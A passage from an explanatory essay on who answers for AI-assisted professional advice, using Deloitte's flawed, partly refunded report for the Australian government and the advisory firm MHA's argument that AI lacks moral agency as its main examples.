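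Deloitte refunded A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). That is about 22% of the contract, so the firm kept more than A$340,000. *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) says that Deloitte apologised in August only for the "inconvenience". In October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised properly. She wrote that Deloitte took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". A month earlier, the firm had told the finance department that staff had reviewed the AI's output in line with its policies.

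By December the partner in charge of the report was leaving Deloitte, and the head of the employment department believed that the firm had disciplined other staff. The finance department had also written to every agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about the quality of the firm's work.

The government got an explanation, an apology, some of its money back and a corrected report. If it had asked a chatbot to write the report, it would have had to do most of this itself. But Deloitte acted only after a journalist asked about the errors, and its reviewers hadn't checked every reference even though the firm would have to answer for the report. The people whose welfare payments the system could cut weren't Deloitte's clients and got none of the refund.

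The Australian government had fewer ways to punish Deloitte than it would have had to punish a careless doctor or solicitor. Management consultants don't need a licence, so no regulator can stop them from practising, although consulting firms may also employ accountants and auditors, who do answer to one. Clients depend mainly on their contracts. The Department of Finance has had a code of conduct for government suppliers since July 2024, and in December 2025 it was still investigating whether Deloitte had broken the code. The finance minister regularly tells the Senate about breaches by consultants, but according to the department, only for contracts worth at least A$2 million, and Deloitte's was too small to be included. Deloitte also states in its letters that an approved professional scheme limits its liability.

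### Firms that sell human advice

The advisory firm MHA says that AI can be a "trusted partner" but not a "trusted advisor". It argues that advising "inherently requires moral agency", because an advisor has to take responsibility for the consequences, and AI can't. MHA also doubts that AI has the experience to apply its knowledge well. For example, AI might not know that two people on a client's team, Bill and Joan, disagree in a way that calls for a particular approach.

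MHA sells human advice, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The conclusion may still be right, but clients should examine the argument carefully. The point about Bill and Joan is weak, because a client could tell the AI about them. MHA also says that AI suggests while humans judge, but that describes how people ought to use AI more than how they always do, as the recruiting director's experience shows.

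Companies that sell AI have a reason to call a product an advisor when they want people to buy it and a tool when someone sues them. OpenAI called its product a tool when an insurer accused the company of practising law.

MHA's claim about responsibility is stronger, but its value to a client depends on what the firm will do if its advice is bad. Before paying extra for a human advisor, a client could ask who will explain a recommendation that goes wrong, how much of the fee the firm would return, and whether the contract limits what the firm would pay for the client's losses. The client could also ask which parts of the work the firm gives to AI and who checks them.
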